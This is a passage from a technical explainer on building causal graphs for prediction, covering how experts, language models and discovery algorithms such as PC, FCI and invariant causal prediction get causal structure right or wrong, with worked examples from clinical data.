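and their average error rate is at least d/2. The average can be higher, because both experts may be wrong about an arrow on which they agree. If the experts choose between an arrow in one direction, an arrow in the other and no arrow, the bound still holds, since two different answers can't both be right.

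In the workshop study, for example, the two graphs differed on eight of the 15 confounders, so d is 8/15, or 53%, and the average error rate on these variables is at least 27%. If all 15 are real confounders, the workshop group missed six and the research team missed two. If only the seven shared ones are real, the research team wrongly included six and the workshop group two. Any other set of real confounders also gives at least eight errors in the two groups' 30 judgements.

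The 27% rate covers only variables that at least one group named. It would be lower if the list also included the many variables that both groups rightly ignored. Some of the differences may also reflect the 30-minute limit more than disagreement. But a missing cause affects a predictor the same way whether someone rejected it or nobody had time to mention it.

A similar calculation gives a rough estimate of how many confounders both groups missed. The research team named seven of the nine confounders on the workshop's list, or 78%. If the 13 confounders it named were also 78% of all the confounders, the total would be about 17, and about two would be missing from both lists. This assumes that every listed confounder is real and that the two lists were independent. But the same research team wrote up both graphs, which probably increased the overlap, so the number missing could be higher.

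The bound extends to larger panels. If nine of 12 experts accept an arrow and three reject it, at least three experts are wrong, and possibly nine.

Agreement between experts does not limit their error rate unless there is reason to think their errors are unrelated. If two experts make independent errors on 10% of arrows, they will disagree on 18% of the arrows. But if they learned the same mistaken theory, they could make the same errors on 10% of arrows, or on 50%, and never disagree.

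Comparing experts with an algorithm avoids some shared errors, because the algorithm doesn't rely on the textbooks the experts learned from. In *An Experiment in Causal Discovery Using a Pneumonia Database*, Spirtes and Cooper ran a discovery algorithm on data from pneumonia patients. It produced statements of the form "A causes B", each with a confidence score, which they compared with physicians' opinions. The physicians' opinions were independent of the algorithm's output. If both had been fairly accurate and had made unrelated errors, they would have agreed more often than expected by chance. So at least one was probably a poor guide to these relations, but the comparison alone can't show which.

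### Combining several graphs

One way to handle individual experts' mistakes is to combine their graphs by majority vote, but small examples show why voting on each arrow separately can fail. *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, by Bradley, Dietrich and List, examines the general problem.

Suppose three experts draw these graphs:

- stress → poor sleep → drinking
- poor sleep → drinking → stress
- drinking → stress → poor sleep

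None of the three experts' graphs has a loop, but two of the three experts accept each of the arrows stress → poor sleep, poor sleep → drinking and drinking → stress, so the majority graph is a loop and not a valid causal graph. The experts can prevent this by agreeing on a time order for the variables before they vote, because every arrow then runs from an earlier variable to a later one.

Even when experts agree on time order, a majority vote on parents can leave out a cause that they all accept. Suppose all three experts believe that smoking causes lung disease, but one thinks it acts through tissue damage, another through inflammation, and the third directly. Each names a different parent of the disease, so no parent has a majority and the combined parent set is empty.

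The voting rule also determines which errors remain. The table shows results for three hypothetical experts who make independent errors, each leaving out 20% of the true parents and wrongly including 10% of the non-parents.

| Rule for including a feature | True parents left out | Non-parents included |
|---|---|---|
| One expert decides alone | 20% | 10% |
| At least one of three lists it | 0.8% | 27% |
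| At least two of three list it | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three list it | 49% | 0.1% |

Rodrigues and colleagues in effect used the most inclusive rule when they kept all 15 confounders. For prediction, this rule makes sense if time order or other knowledge has already excluded the effects of the target. The remaining non-parents are then mostly harmless, under the same conditions as the yellow finger stains. If effects of the target can get onto the list, the rule includes every false cause that any expert names. If all three experts make exactly the same mistakes, every rule leaves out 20% of the parents and includes 10% of the non-parents, so voting is no better than asking one expert.

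### A heart trial with a known answer

The Coronary Drug Project made it possible to score causal graphs by their results. Between 1966 and 1969, this trial enrolled 8,341 men who had already had a heart attack and randomly assigned them to one of several drugs or a placebo. According to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, about a third of the men in the placebo group took less than 80% of their pills. In 1980, the investigators reported that men who took their placebo regularly survived longer than men who did not, and that statistical adjustment could not remove the difference.

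Taking a placebo should not prevent death, so any difference in mortality between men who take more of their pills and men who take fewer should come from other causes, such as sicker men skipping pills. An analyst can therefore test a causal graph by deriving its adjustment set, estimating the effect of taking the placebo, and checking how far the estimate is from zero.

*Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) describes two such analyses of the 2,787 men in the placebo group. The earlier one, from 2016, reduced the difference in five-year survival from 10.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.5 to 14.4) to 2.5 points (−2.1 to 7.0). The important addition was adjusting for changes in the men's health during the trial. A man whose heart condition worsens may stop taking his pills and then die, and measurements from the start of the trial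 can't capture that change in his health.

They used inverse-probability weighting. At each four-monthly visit, a model estimates how likely a man with a given medical history was to take his pills as he did. Men whose pill-taking was unlikely given their history receive more weight. If the model is right and includes all the relevant variables, taking the pills is no longer related to earlier health in the weighted data.

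The 2018 analysis also accounted for when each man died. It used 39 variables from the start of the trial and updated most of them at later visits. The table shows how much higher estimated five-year mortality was among men who never took at least 80% of their pills than among men who always did. Differences are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| How the model treats pill-taking | No adjustment | Adjusted for health at the start | Also adjusted for later health |
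|---|---|---|---|
| Follows each man until his pill-taking changes | 9.6 (−7.0 to 28.9) | 1.5 (−11.0 to 16.4) | 0.01 (−12.2 to 13.2) |
| Average over time | 6.7 (−3.2 to 16.5) | 2.6 (−5.8 to 11.1) | 0.2 (−8.2 to 8.6) |
| Average, with an effect that changes over time | 6.0 (−5.8 to 18.0) | 1.6 (−8.4 to 11.6) | −0.7 (−12.2 to 10.7) |
| Latest visit plus earlier average | 11.6 (−1.0 to 24.2) | 6.4 (−3.9 to 16.8) | 4.5 (−6.3 to 15.3) |
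| Latest visit plus earlier average, with an effect that changes over time | 10.3 (−2.3 to 22.9) | 4.0 (−6.0 to 14.1) | 2.4 (−9.3 to 14.1) |

Each adjustment moved the estimate closer to zero in all five models. But every interval in the table includes zero, even without any adjustment, so an interval that includes zero is weak evidence that the adjustment worked in these models. The fully adjusted intervals are between 17 and 25 points wide. The test can detect a graph that leaves a large bias, but it can hardly distinguish a good graph from a slightly better one.

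In *Synthesizing Subject-matter Expertise for Variable Selection in Causal Effect Estimation*, Debertin, Jurado Vélez and colleagues (2024) used the trial to compare ways of choosing a graph's variables and arrows. When they adjusted only for health at the start of the trial, the adjustment sets from all the graphs gave similar, biased estimates. When they also adjusted for later health, the best results came from a graph whose makers had concentrated on prognostic factors, which are variables that help predict death. They therefore recommend starting a hand-drawn graph by listing all the potential prognostic factors for the outcome.

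All the graphs did about equally badly in the simpler analysis because it ignored changes in health, and no choice among the starting variables could correct for that. Someone who ran only this analysis might have wrongly concluded that the choice of graph doesn't matter.

Gururaghavendran and Murray asked whether a novice could replace the experts with discovery algorithms on the same data. A machine-written overview of their study, *Can algorithms replace expert knowledge for causal inference* (2026), describes 17 runs with four common algorithms (PC, FCI, FGES and GRaSP). The runs differed in their statistical thresholds and in whether the algorithm received a time order for the variables, and they produced 15 adjustment sets. Many runs used 100 random resamples of the data. Combining the resulting graphs often created loops, so the researchers kept every variable that appeared as a possible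 cause of death or of pill-taking in at least one resample.

When the analyses adjusted only for health at the start, the algorithms' sets removed roughly 36% of the bias, about as much as earlier published analyses. When the analyses adjusted for later health, the algorithms' sets left more bias than the set chosen by the trial's original experts. Only about half of the analyses were compatible with an effect of zero. The overview reports that the researchers advise against using these algorithms without help from someone who knows them well. The novice had to choose the algorithm, the threshold and the rule for removing loops, and without a known answer could not have told which of the 15 sets to trust.

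Both comparisons rest on one trial and one effect, and Murray and Hernán note that the test depends on the placebo having no psychological or biological effect on mortality. The researchers also knew the right answer in advance, which analysts rarely do. The test evaluates the adjustment set as a whole. Two different graphs can imply the same set, and two errors in a graph can cancel, so an estimate near zero doesn't confirm that each arrow is correct.

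### From adjustment sets to parent sets

A panel can choose the right adjustment set and still miss several parents. If asbestos exposure is unrelated to smoking, an analyst can estimate the effect of smoking on disease without adjusting for asbestos, but a predictor that leaves asbestos out does worse as soon as exposure to it shifts. An analyst who wants the total effect of smoking must not adjust for tissue damage that smoking causes, but if that damage directly causes the disease, it belongs in the parent set.

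The harm from including a wrong variable also differs between estimating an effect and making predictions. Debertin and colleagues found support for the theoretical warning that including a variable that affects only the exposure may leave more bias in the estimated effect. In a predictor, such a variable can be as harmless as the finger stains.

The judgements about arrows into the outcome do apply to prediction, because an expert who overlooks a cause of death or mistakes a symptom for a cause makes the same error whatever the graph is for. The advice to start from prognostic factors is also useful, provided the analyst then separates causes from effects, since a symptom can be an excellent prognostic factor.

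Taking the placebo predicted survival but did not cause it. A model without good records of the men's health would use it as a sign of better health, and its predictions would fail if a new reminder system got sick and healthy men alike to take their pills. A model with good records would rely on it much less, since little of the association remained after Murray and Hernán adjusted for the men's health.

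## Causal graphs written by language models

An analyst without a panel of experts can ask the same questions of a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how text continues. The model usually receives only the variables' names and perhaps a short description of each. It receives no patient data, so the arrows in its graph reflect what people have written about the subject.

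### What goes in and what comes out

*Causal Order* (Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) uses an example similar to the invented clinic. In the example, smoking damages the lungs, the damage causes respiratory disease, and smoking has no other effect on the disease. The table shows how a model that makes no factual mistakes would answer three kinds of question.

| What the analyst asks for | Reply | Parent set for respiratory disease |
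|---|---|---|
| Each pair separately ("does A cause B?") | smoking → damage, damage → disease, smoking → disease | Damage and smoking |
| The whole graph at once | smoking → damage → disease | Damage |
| An order, with causes first | smoking, damage, disease | Damage, smoking or both, for the data to decide |

The pairwise reply has an extra arrow from smoking to respiratory disease, although each answer is correct. Smoking does cause respiratory disease, and the model can't tell from a question that names only these two variables that lung damage is also in the graph. In a chain of six variables, the same procedure would add ten arrows to the five true ones.

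Vashishtha and colleagues therefore prefer to ask the model for a causal order of the variables. An order is often enough for prediction, because the variables before the target in a correct order include all its recorded parents and none of its effects. If there is no hidden confounder, the extra variables are as harmless in large samples as the yellow finger stains.

The methods also differ in how many questions they require. Twenty variables form 190 pairs, but the breadth-first search described in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) needs only about 21 questions: one to identify the variables with no causes in the graph, and one per variable to identify its direct effects. The drawback is that each answer is treated as final before the search continues. Other prompts elicit degrees of belief, such as one in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace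 the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) that uses a scale from −10 (B is clearly upstream of A) to 10 (A is clearly upstream of B).

### Early success and the problem of recall

Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues made the best-known early case for using language models to write causal graphs in 2023. They asked the models multiple-choice questions about pairs of variables. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) reports that in this and similar experiments, language models given only the variables' names outperformed traditional statistical algorithms.

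Critics replied that the models might be repeating answers from their training data. *Causal Parrots* (2023) is the best-known statement of this objection. Many of the test graphs, including Asia, an eight-variable graph about lung disease, come from the public repository bnlearn and have been in textbooks and tutorials for decades.

Amit Sharma, who had worked on the 2023 study with Kıcıman, later helped test the objection in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave GPT-4 part of a published graph and asked for the rest. They scored the replies by F1, which combines precision (the share of proposed items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that the model proposed) and has a maximum of 1.

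GPT-4 listed every variable in the Cancer, Child and Alarm graphs when given only each dataset's name. This is strong evidence of memorisation, because medical reasoning can't produce the variable list of a particular file. GPT-4 also reproduced every arrow in Asia, Cancer and Earthquake when given all the variables, but this is weaker evidence because general knowledge would supply many of those arrows. Its F1 for arrows was between 0.36 and 0.49 on the larger Child, Insurance and Alarm graphs, so it had memorised some variable lists better than the arrows between them.

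Memorisation also varies by model and graph. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), gpt-5-nano reproduced the Asia network almost perfectly but showed little or no memory of four others, including Alarm. *DMCD* (2026) tested its own method for memorisation in two ways, by asking the model to complete distinctive sentences from the benchmark papers and to name each paper from a description of its variables. It found no evidence that memorised graphs explained the method's results. But a model could have learned a graph's arrows without being able to name the paper they came from.

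### Less familiar graphs

A more direct test uses graphs the models are unlikely to have seen. Srivastava and colleagues tested GPT-4 on four graphs from recent research, using a version whose training data ended in 2021, before the graphs appeared. The table shows the results of a breadth-first search on these graphs. The same method had an F1 of 0.93 on the Asia graph.

| Graph | Variables | True arrows | Precision | Recall | F1 |
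|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the lungs | 11 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 19 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Bus delays in Sweden | 11 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| COVID-19 complications | 63 | 138 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The scores in the first row correspond to ten proposed arrows, of which nine were right, and eleven true arrows were missing. Asking about each pair separately gave about 27 arrows for the same graph, of which only seven were right. Some of the extra arrows probably came from indirect effects, as in the smoking example.

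The arrows counted as "true" here are expert opinion. The Alzheimer's graph contains every arrow that at least two of five experts accepted. They disagreed substantially, so GPT-4 may have been marked wrong in some cases where the experts were mistaken.

Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, built new graphs by generating random graph shapes and matching them to parts of CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims extracted from web text. A model's training data may include each claim, but probably not the combination. In a single run of breadth-first search with gemini-2.5-flash, the average F1 was 0.63 with five variables, 0.44 with ten and 0.36 with fifteen. Random graphs scored 0.31, 0.18 and 0.12 respectively.

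These scores could be too high, because another language model wrote the variable descriptions with access to the true graph. They could also be too low, because a model loses points for proposing any real causal relation missing from CauseNet.

Size may explain as much of the decline as unfamiliarity. Lyu, Turcan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and LLM priors*, asked GPT-4o-mini to produce whole graphs. Its F1 was 0.78 on Asia and 0.55 on both the Alzheimer's graph and the smaller COVID-19 graph. But it was only 0.32 on Child, which has 20 variables and has long been public, and zero on a published graph with 76 variables. Lyu and colleagues regard the COVID-19 graphs as newer than the model's training data, but this is doubtful because Srivastava and colleagues date the graphs' release to February 2022.

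All these models are now old, and current ones may do better. Lyu and colleagues found little difference between seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in their own method, which combines a language model with data. However, they tested the models on three published graphs, and the data may have compensated for weaker answers.

### Recalling causes and inferring them

Recalling a known graph can be enough when an analyst needs a parent set, even though it doesn't show how a model would handle a new graph. The arrow from smoking to lung disease is correct even if the model learned it from a textbook. Srivastava and colleagues point out that most scientific studies mix known variables with new ones, so a model that only recalls published facts can still fill in part of the graph. In *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) similarly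 thought that the models of their time could answer questions from existing causal knowledge, but could not yet discover new knowledge satisfactorily or support high-stakes decisions that need high precision.

Recall is less useful for facts about a particular dataset. No textbook records whether a given clinic asks about smoking before or after diagnosis. This may also explain the low score on bus delays, since variables such as "dwell time" and "scheduled headway" are specific to how a transport agency keeps its records.

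Lyu and colleagues tested how much a language model's answers depend on variable names by replacing some names and descriptions in the Insurance graph with uninformative ones. As they replaced more, the model gave fewer correct causal directions, but the number of wrong ones stayed small. Allowing "undecided" as an answer probably helped keep that number small.

Inferring structure from evidence is a separate skill. In *CausaLab* (2026), models had to work out a causal system by observing it and running experiments. GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting, reached 100% task accuracy with three variables and 92% with five. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 90% with three variables to 16% with seven. So a recent model can infer small structures without having memorised them, but these results are little evidence of how well it answers when given only a list of names.

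### Wording, order and loops

A causal graph is not much use if it changes whenever the question is rephrased. *Causal Parrots* found that a change of wording could alter the predicted graph significantly. *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?* (2024) changed only the order of the multiple-choice options and found that this strongly affected which variables the model labelled as confounders.

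*Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) compared models' answers to "does A cause B?" and the passive form, "is B caused by A?". The answers were reasonably consistent when A was the cause, but much less so when the question had cause and effect the wrong way round. This is worrying for anyone choosing a parent set, because a wrong yes to a reversed question such as "does cough cause lung disease?" adds an anticausal feature.

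Pairwise answers can also contradict each other by forming loops. When Vashishtha and colleagues asked GPT-4 about every pair in the Child graph, the answers contained more than 10,000 loops. That number exaggerates the amount of error, because one wrong answer can create many loops. If 20 variables are ordered and each has an arrow to every later one, reversing the arrow from the first to the last creates 262,143 loops. But even one loop rules out a valid order. Human annotators without training in causality also produced loops, an average of three when they answered pairwise questions about a seven-variable version of the Asia graph.

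Vashishtha and colleagues reduced the problem by asking about three variables at a time and requiring an answer without loops. A model that has drawn A → C and C → B then can't make the mistake of drawing B → A. Because each pair appears in several triplets, they took a majority vote, consulted a stronger model on ties and deleted uncertain arrows that would leave a loop. With GPT-3.5 as the main model, the final order for Child had no loops and contradicted only one true arrow. The method needs 1,140 questions for 20 variables, compared with 190 when asking about pairs.

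More recent methods build in similar checks. *CauTion* (2026) queries the model twice about the direction of each arrow, in opposite framings, and keeps only consistent answers. If loops remain, the model receives the uncertain arrows again and can reverse or remove them. Li and Russo keep only the claims that appear in the answers to all five repeated queries. These filters remove answers that vary by chance but, like votes among experts, can't remove a mistake that is the same every time.

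### Language models as advisers to an algorithm

An analyst can give the model's graph to a discovery algorithm as prior knowledge instead of accepting it as the answer. In the smoking example, data might show that smoking is related to damage and damage to disease, but not the direction of either link. The order "smoking, damage, disease" then determines the direction of both arrows.

Srivastava and colleagues gave the language model more weight by using an algorithm that kept every connection the model proposed, even if a statistical test suggested removing it. On the smaller COVID-19 graph, recall rose from 0.45 to 0.80 and precision fell from 0.90 to 0.64. The new figures correspond to 16 correct arrows and nine wrong ones. These conditions were favourable because the researchers simulated the data from the experts' graph, so the data contained no hidden confounders or measurement error.

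Lyu and colleagues used the language model only to orient connections that the data had already suggested. They showed it the relevant test results, shuffled the answer options and discarded directions that conflicted with the data. Across 13 graphs, an average of 5.0% of the remaining directions were wrong, compared with 27.1% of the first directions that a standard algorithm found from data alone. On the four largest graphs, where GPT-4o-mini had done badly at producing the whole graph, this method's error rate was 11.2%. These rates apply only to the directions left after filtering, so an analyst shouldn't expect them from unfiltered answers.

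Li and Russo found that adding a language model's claims to an algorithm lowered F1 by 0.12 on average when the claims were poor and the statistical evidence was good. When the model received names without descriptions, the largest average loss was 0.01. Descriptions often improved the claims, but they could also make them worse.

### From the graph to predictions

None of these studies trained a predictor on the parents that a language model named and then tested it in a new environment. Vashishtha and colleagues went on to perform causal discovery and estimate causal effects. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) uses five successive prompts to draw a graph for a hospital application, and also estimates causal effects.

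The published scores allow a rough guess at how often a method finds all of a variable's parents. In three of the four newer graphs, the median variable has two parents. If a model independently finds each arrow with probability 0.45, it finds both parents about 20% of the time. With the hybrid method's recall of 0.80, it finds both 64% of the time.

F1 is a poor guide to how a graph's errors will affect prediction, because it counts all wrong arrows equally. Adding smoking to the parents of respiratory disease lowers the score as much as adding cough, but only adding cough makes the predictions vulnerable to a shift in the added variable's own mechanism. Errors in a causal order are easier to interpret. With GPT-3.5 as the main model, the triplet method's order for the Alzheimer's graph contradicted four true arrows. For each of these arrows, an analyst who used all the earlier variables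 as features would leave out a parent when predicting the effect and include an anticausal feature when predicting the cause.

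## How discovery algorithms infer causes and why they err

A discovery algorithm infers a causal graph from the patients' records, rather than from the names of the variables as a language model does. It often does this by checking which variables remain related when it holds others fixed. The standard example is PC, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Many later algorithms extend it.

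### The PC algorithm on four variables

Suppose the clinic records smoking, asbestos exposure, disease and cough. Smoking and asbestos exposure are unrelated, both cause the disease, and the disease causes the cough. PC receives the records but not these causal relations, and works in four steps.

1. It links every pair of variables, which gives six links.
2. It deletes links. For each linked pair, it tests whether the two variables are independent, first with nothing held fixed, then given one other variable, then given two. As soon as a test finds independence, PC deletes the link and records which variables it was holding fixed. Smoking and asbestos are independent with nothing held fixed. Smoking and cough are related, but not among patients who are equally ill, so PC deletes that link too. The same happens to the link between asbestos and cough. Three links remain, all of them to the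 disease.
3. It looks for colliders. A collider is a variable with arrows pointing into it from two others. Smoking and asbestos are both linked to the disease but not to each other, and they were independent without holding the disease fixed. If the disease caused either of them, they would have been related through it. Both arrows must therefore point into the disease.
4. It works out what follows for the other links. An arrow from cough to disease would make the disease a collider between smoking and cough, which would then be independent with nothing held fixed. The tests found that they were related, so the arrow must run from disease to cough.

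The parent set, smoking and asbestos, is correct. PC also identifies cough as an effect without using medical knowledge or the order in which the variables occurred.

Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, list four assumptions behind this reasoning. Each variable must be independent of everything it does not affect once its parents are known, faithfulness must hold, there must be no hidden common causes, and every test result must be correct. They call the last assumption arguably the most fragile in practice.

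### What one wrong test does

The table shows what PC returns in the same example when a single test goes wrong and all the others are correct.

| Wrong result, with nothing held fixed | What PC returns | Parents of the disease |
|---|---|---|
| None | smoking → disease ← asbestos, disease → cough | Smoking and asbestos |
| Smoking and cough appear independent | Arrows from smoking, asbestos and cough into disease | Smoking, asbestos and cough |
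| Smoking and asbestos appear related | Four links without directions | Undetermined |
| Asbestos and disease appear independent | smoking – disease – cough without directions, asbestos unconnected | Undetermined, asbestos excluded |

The first mistake is plausible in a small sample because cough reflects smoking only through the disease, so its correlation with smoking is weaker than the disease's. PC then deletes the link between smoking and cough without holding the disease fixed. As a result, it treats the disease as a collider and draws an arrow from cough to the disease, which adds an anticausal feature to the parent set.

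The second mistake is a false alarm, which a test at the 5% level produces in about one sample in twenty. PC then keeps the link between smoking and asbestos, because the two really are related among equally ill patients. Those who haven't smoked are more likely to have been exposed to asbestos. With that link in place, PC can't identify the collider, so it can't determine the direction of any link.

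Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *How PC-based Methods Err*, studied when such errors can be detected. Their coherency score is the share of PC's test results that agree with the graph it returns. In the example where cough becomes a parent, two of PC's 16 test results contradict the final graph, so the score is 14/16, or 0.875. The graph implies that asbestos and cough are independent, and that they become related once the disease is held fixed, but the tests found the opposite in both cases.

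Without asbestos in the data, the same mistake cannot be detected from the test results. Faltenbacher and colleagues consider a chain like smoking → disease → cough in which each effect is only 0.2, so the correlation between smoking and cough is about 0.04. If the test misses this correlation, PC returns smoking → disease ← cough, which agrees with all its test results. By the standard formula, a test at the 5% level would miss the correlation in about 76% of samples of 1,000 patients and 2.5% of samples of 10,000. Faltenbacher and colleagues report that most of their simulations made this error even at a sample size of 10,000, which is hard to reconcile with the formula.

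They also ran PC on a public dataset of 392 cars with six variables. The standard version reports no conflicts, but the coherency score was 0.917. Fuel economy and engine displacement tested independent given three pairs of variables, only one of which included horsepower. If PC relies on the pair that includes horsepower, it doesn't make horsepower a collider. If it relies on either of the others, it does, and it draws an arrow from fuel economy to horsepower, which is backwards from an engineer's point of view. Both graphs have the same score, so the score can't be used to choose between them.

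A mistake can also affect distant arrows, because PC derives some directions from others. In one example, two colliders at opposite ends of a chain imply opposite directions for the links between them. PC can mark those links as conflicting. But if one collider was a mistake, the arrows that PC derived from it on the other side are also unreliable, and PC does not mark them. Some software settles conflicts by letting later directions overwrite earlier ones, which makes the result depend on the order of the variables.

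Across about 10,000 random graphs with four to nine variables, the average score fell as PC's output moved further from the true graph. A low score is therefore a useful warning, but a graph that scores 1 may still be wrong. PC also sometimes reaches the right graph despite incorrect tests, so a score below 1 doesn't prove that the graph is wrong.

### Graphs that observational data cannot tell apart

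Even perfect tests can leave a parent unidentified. With only smoking, disease and cough in the data, three graphs imply exactly the same independence, between smoking and cough given the disease:

- smoking → disease → cough
- smoking ← disease → cough
- smoking ← disease ← cough

The parent set of the disease is smoking in the first graph, empty in the second and cough in the third. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. PC returns what equivalent graphs have in common, which here is a chain of links without arrowheads.

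More patients don't help. In the linear model used earlier, smoking X has variance 1, severity is Y = X + ε and cough is Z = Y + η, with normal noise of variance 1. Now reverse the chain. Let Z be normal with variance 3, and let

Y = (2/3)Z + ε′ and X = (1/2)Y + η′

where the noise terms ε′ and η′ are independent and normal, with variances 2/3 and 1/2. This model produces exactly the same joint distribution of smoking, severity and cough. Yet a virus that shifts cough would leave severity unchanged in the first model and change it in the second.

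An analyst who accepts only links with an arrowhead into the disease would have an empty parent set here, and one who accepts every linked variable would include cough. Knowing that patients smoked before they fell ill would be enough to identify smoking as a cause of the disease and cough as an effect. A record of asbestos exposure would also be enough, because a second cause, unrelated to smoking, makes the disease a collider, as in the four-variable example.

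### What other algorithms add or assume

FCI (Fast Causal Inference) works like PC but allows for hidden common causes. Each end of a link in its output can have an arrowhead, a tail or a circle, and a circle means that the tests can't determine which of the other two marks belongs there. In the four-variable example, FCI would still find that the disease causes the cough. It would put circles at the smoking and asbestos ends of the other links, since either might cause the disease or only share a hidden cause with it. FCI therefore rules out cough as a parent of the disease but doesn't confirm the two real parents.

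Faltenbacher and colleagues give an example where allowing for hidden causes helps. Four variables form a ring, and each neighbouring pair shares a hidden cause. Even with error-free tests, PC's rules point every link both ways. Whichever way PC resolves this conflict, its graph contradicts one of the 16 test results. FCI can represent the hidden causes, and its output contradicts none of the results.

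Score-based methods compare whole graphs instead of deleting one link at a time, so no single test decides whether a link stays. Greedy equivalence search (GES), for example, looks for the class of Markov equivalent graphs that best fits the data, after a penalty for complexity. It still can't choose among the graphs within a class, and it may stop before it reaches the best class.

Another group of methods uses the form of the noise to find causal directions. LiNGAM assumes linear effects and noise that is not normally distributed. In the reversed model above, the noise ε′ is independent of cough only because all the variables are normally distributed. If the noise were not normal, regressing severity on cough would leave residuals that are uncorrelated with cough but still depend on it, which shows that the equation runs in the wrong direction. Related methods rely on nonlinear effects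 or on equal noise variances. All of these methods can identify directions that PC leaves open, provided their assumptions about the noise or the effects are right.

### Causes that nearly cancel

PC deletes a link after a single finding of independence, so it loses a parent whose effects cancel. Faltenbacher and colleagues give an example in which X raises Z, Z raises W, and the target is Y = 2X − 2W + noise. An extra unit of X adds 2 to Y directly and subtracts 2 through W, so X and Y are independent even though X is a parent of Y. PC returns the chain X – Z – W – Y without directions, so it drops one parent and can't tell whether the other, W, is a cause or an effect of Y. The average coherency score was 0.88 with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples because this error doesn't come from a shortage of data.

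Exact cancellation is very unlikely, but in a finite sample a near-cancellation causes the same error. Let W = X + noise and Y = 0.5X − 0.45W + noise, where X and the two independent noise terms each have variance 1. The total effect of X on Y is then 0.05, the variance of Y is about 1.2, and the correlation between X and Y is about 0.046. A test at the 5% level needs about 3,800 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting this correlation. If W had no effect on Y, about 37 patients would be enough.

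With W held fixed, the correlation between X and Y is 0.33, which is evidence of the direct effect. But PC first tests X and Y with nothing held fixed, and once it has deleted the link between them, it never runs the test that holds W fixed. An ordinary regression of Y on X and W would easily find the effect of X.

*Since Faithfulness Fails* (Olko, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such weak dependences are, using a stricter condition called λ-strong faithfulness. Whenever the graph implies that two variables are related given some set of others, the condition requires their partial correlation to be larger than λ in absolute value. If it holds only for a small λ, at least one dependence is hard to detect. Uhler and colleagues proved in 2013 that, for linear models, the share of distributions meeting the condition falls exponentially as graphs get larger and denser.

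Olko and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated nonlinear data. Among sparse random graphs with only six variables, about half of the distributions met the condition at λ = 0.03, and about 20% did at λ = 0.1. For comparison, detecting a single correlation of 0.03 with 80% probability takes about 8,700 observations, and detecting one of 0.1 takes about 780.

### How much this limits neural methods

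Neural discovery methods use neural networks to describe how each variable depends on its parents, and usually search for the graph at the same time. To find out how much of these methods' error comes from the data, Olko and colleagues removed other sources of error as far as they could. They generated 90 datasets from five-variable graphs, using small neural networks for the causal effects. They then trained a separate network for each possible parent set of each variable, with the same architecture as the generating networks, and scored every possible graph so they could not miss the best one.

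| Observations | Datasets with the right graph, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| 80 | 6 |
| 250 | 26 |
| 2,500 | 34 |
| 8,000 | 35 |

A graph is correct here if it is Markov equivalent to the true one. With 2,500 or 8,000 observations, the average graph still had almost two errors, or nearly 25% of its edges. The estimated λ was around 0.2 for datasets that needed only 20 observations and always below 0.05 for those that needed 8,000.

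Olko and colleagues looked at ten further datasets more closely. With 800 observations, an average of 45.5 wrong graphs per dataset scored significantly better than the best correct one. With 8,000 observations, the average fell to 1.3, but one dataset still had 11 such graphs. A method that always finds the highest-scoring graph would return a wrong one in these cases.

They then tested four published neural methods (DCDI, BayesDAG, DiBS and SDCD). Average F1 scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.85 on graphs with five variables, from 0.52 to 0.61 with ten, and from 0.23 to 0.73 with thirty. They also report that all the methods predicted more than half of the edges incorrectly, a worse result than these scores suggest. With ten variables, more data did not consistently improve performance. DiBS, for example, stopped improving after about 800 observations.

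Across 90 distributions with ten variables, the rank correlation between the estimated λ and the methods' average error was −0.46. Weak dependences therefore explain part of why some datasets are harder than others, but probably far from all of it. Olko and colleagues conclude that neural discovery needs a new paradigm rather than better networks. Their evidence comes from random graphs with random functions, and they acknowledge that real systems may differ. They also note that interventional data might reduce the need for faithfulness.

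### Invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters and colleagues introduced, uses differences between environments to infer the causes of one target, without inferring the whole graph. It doesn't need faithfulness to guard against false causes. For every possible set of features, ICP tests whether the target has the same relation to that set in all environments. It returns only the features that belong to every set that passes. A fast version of the test fits one regression per set to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals between environments.

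The invented towns from the beginning illustrate this. Town B has a tobacco tax, and a winter virus in Town A makes healthy people cough. The table assumes unlimited data.

| Feature set | Towns A and B | Town A, normal and winter | All three environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Smoking | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Cough | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Smoking and cough | Passes | Fails | Fails |
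| **Returned by ICP** | Smoking | Nothing | Smoking |

The set with smoking and cough also passes when we compare the two towns, because nothing has interfered with cough. Taking the intersection still removes cough.

The intersection also gives ICP its guarantee. If there is no hidden confounder, the clinic records the features accurately and no environment changes the target's own mechanism, the true parents form an invariant set. A valid test at level α rejects this set with probability at most α. Whenever the set passes, the intersection can contain only true parents, whatever the other tests show. Hence

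P(every returned feature is a parent) ≥ 1 − α

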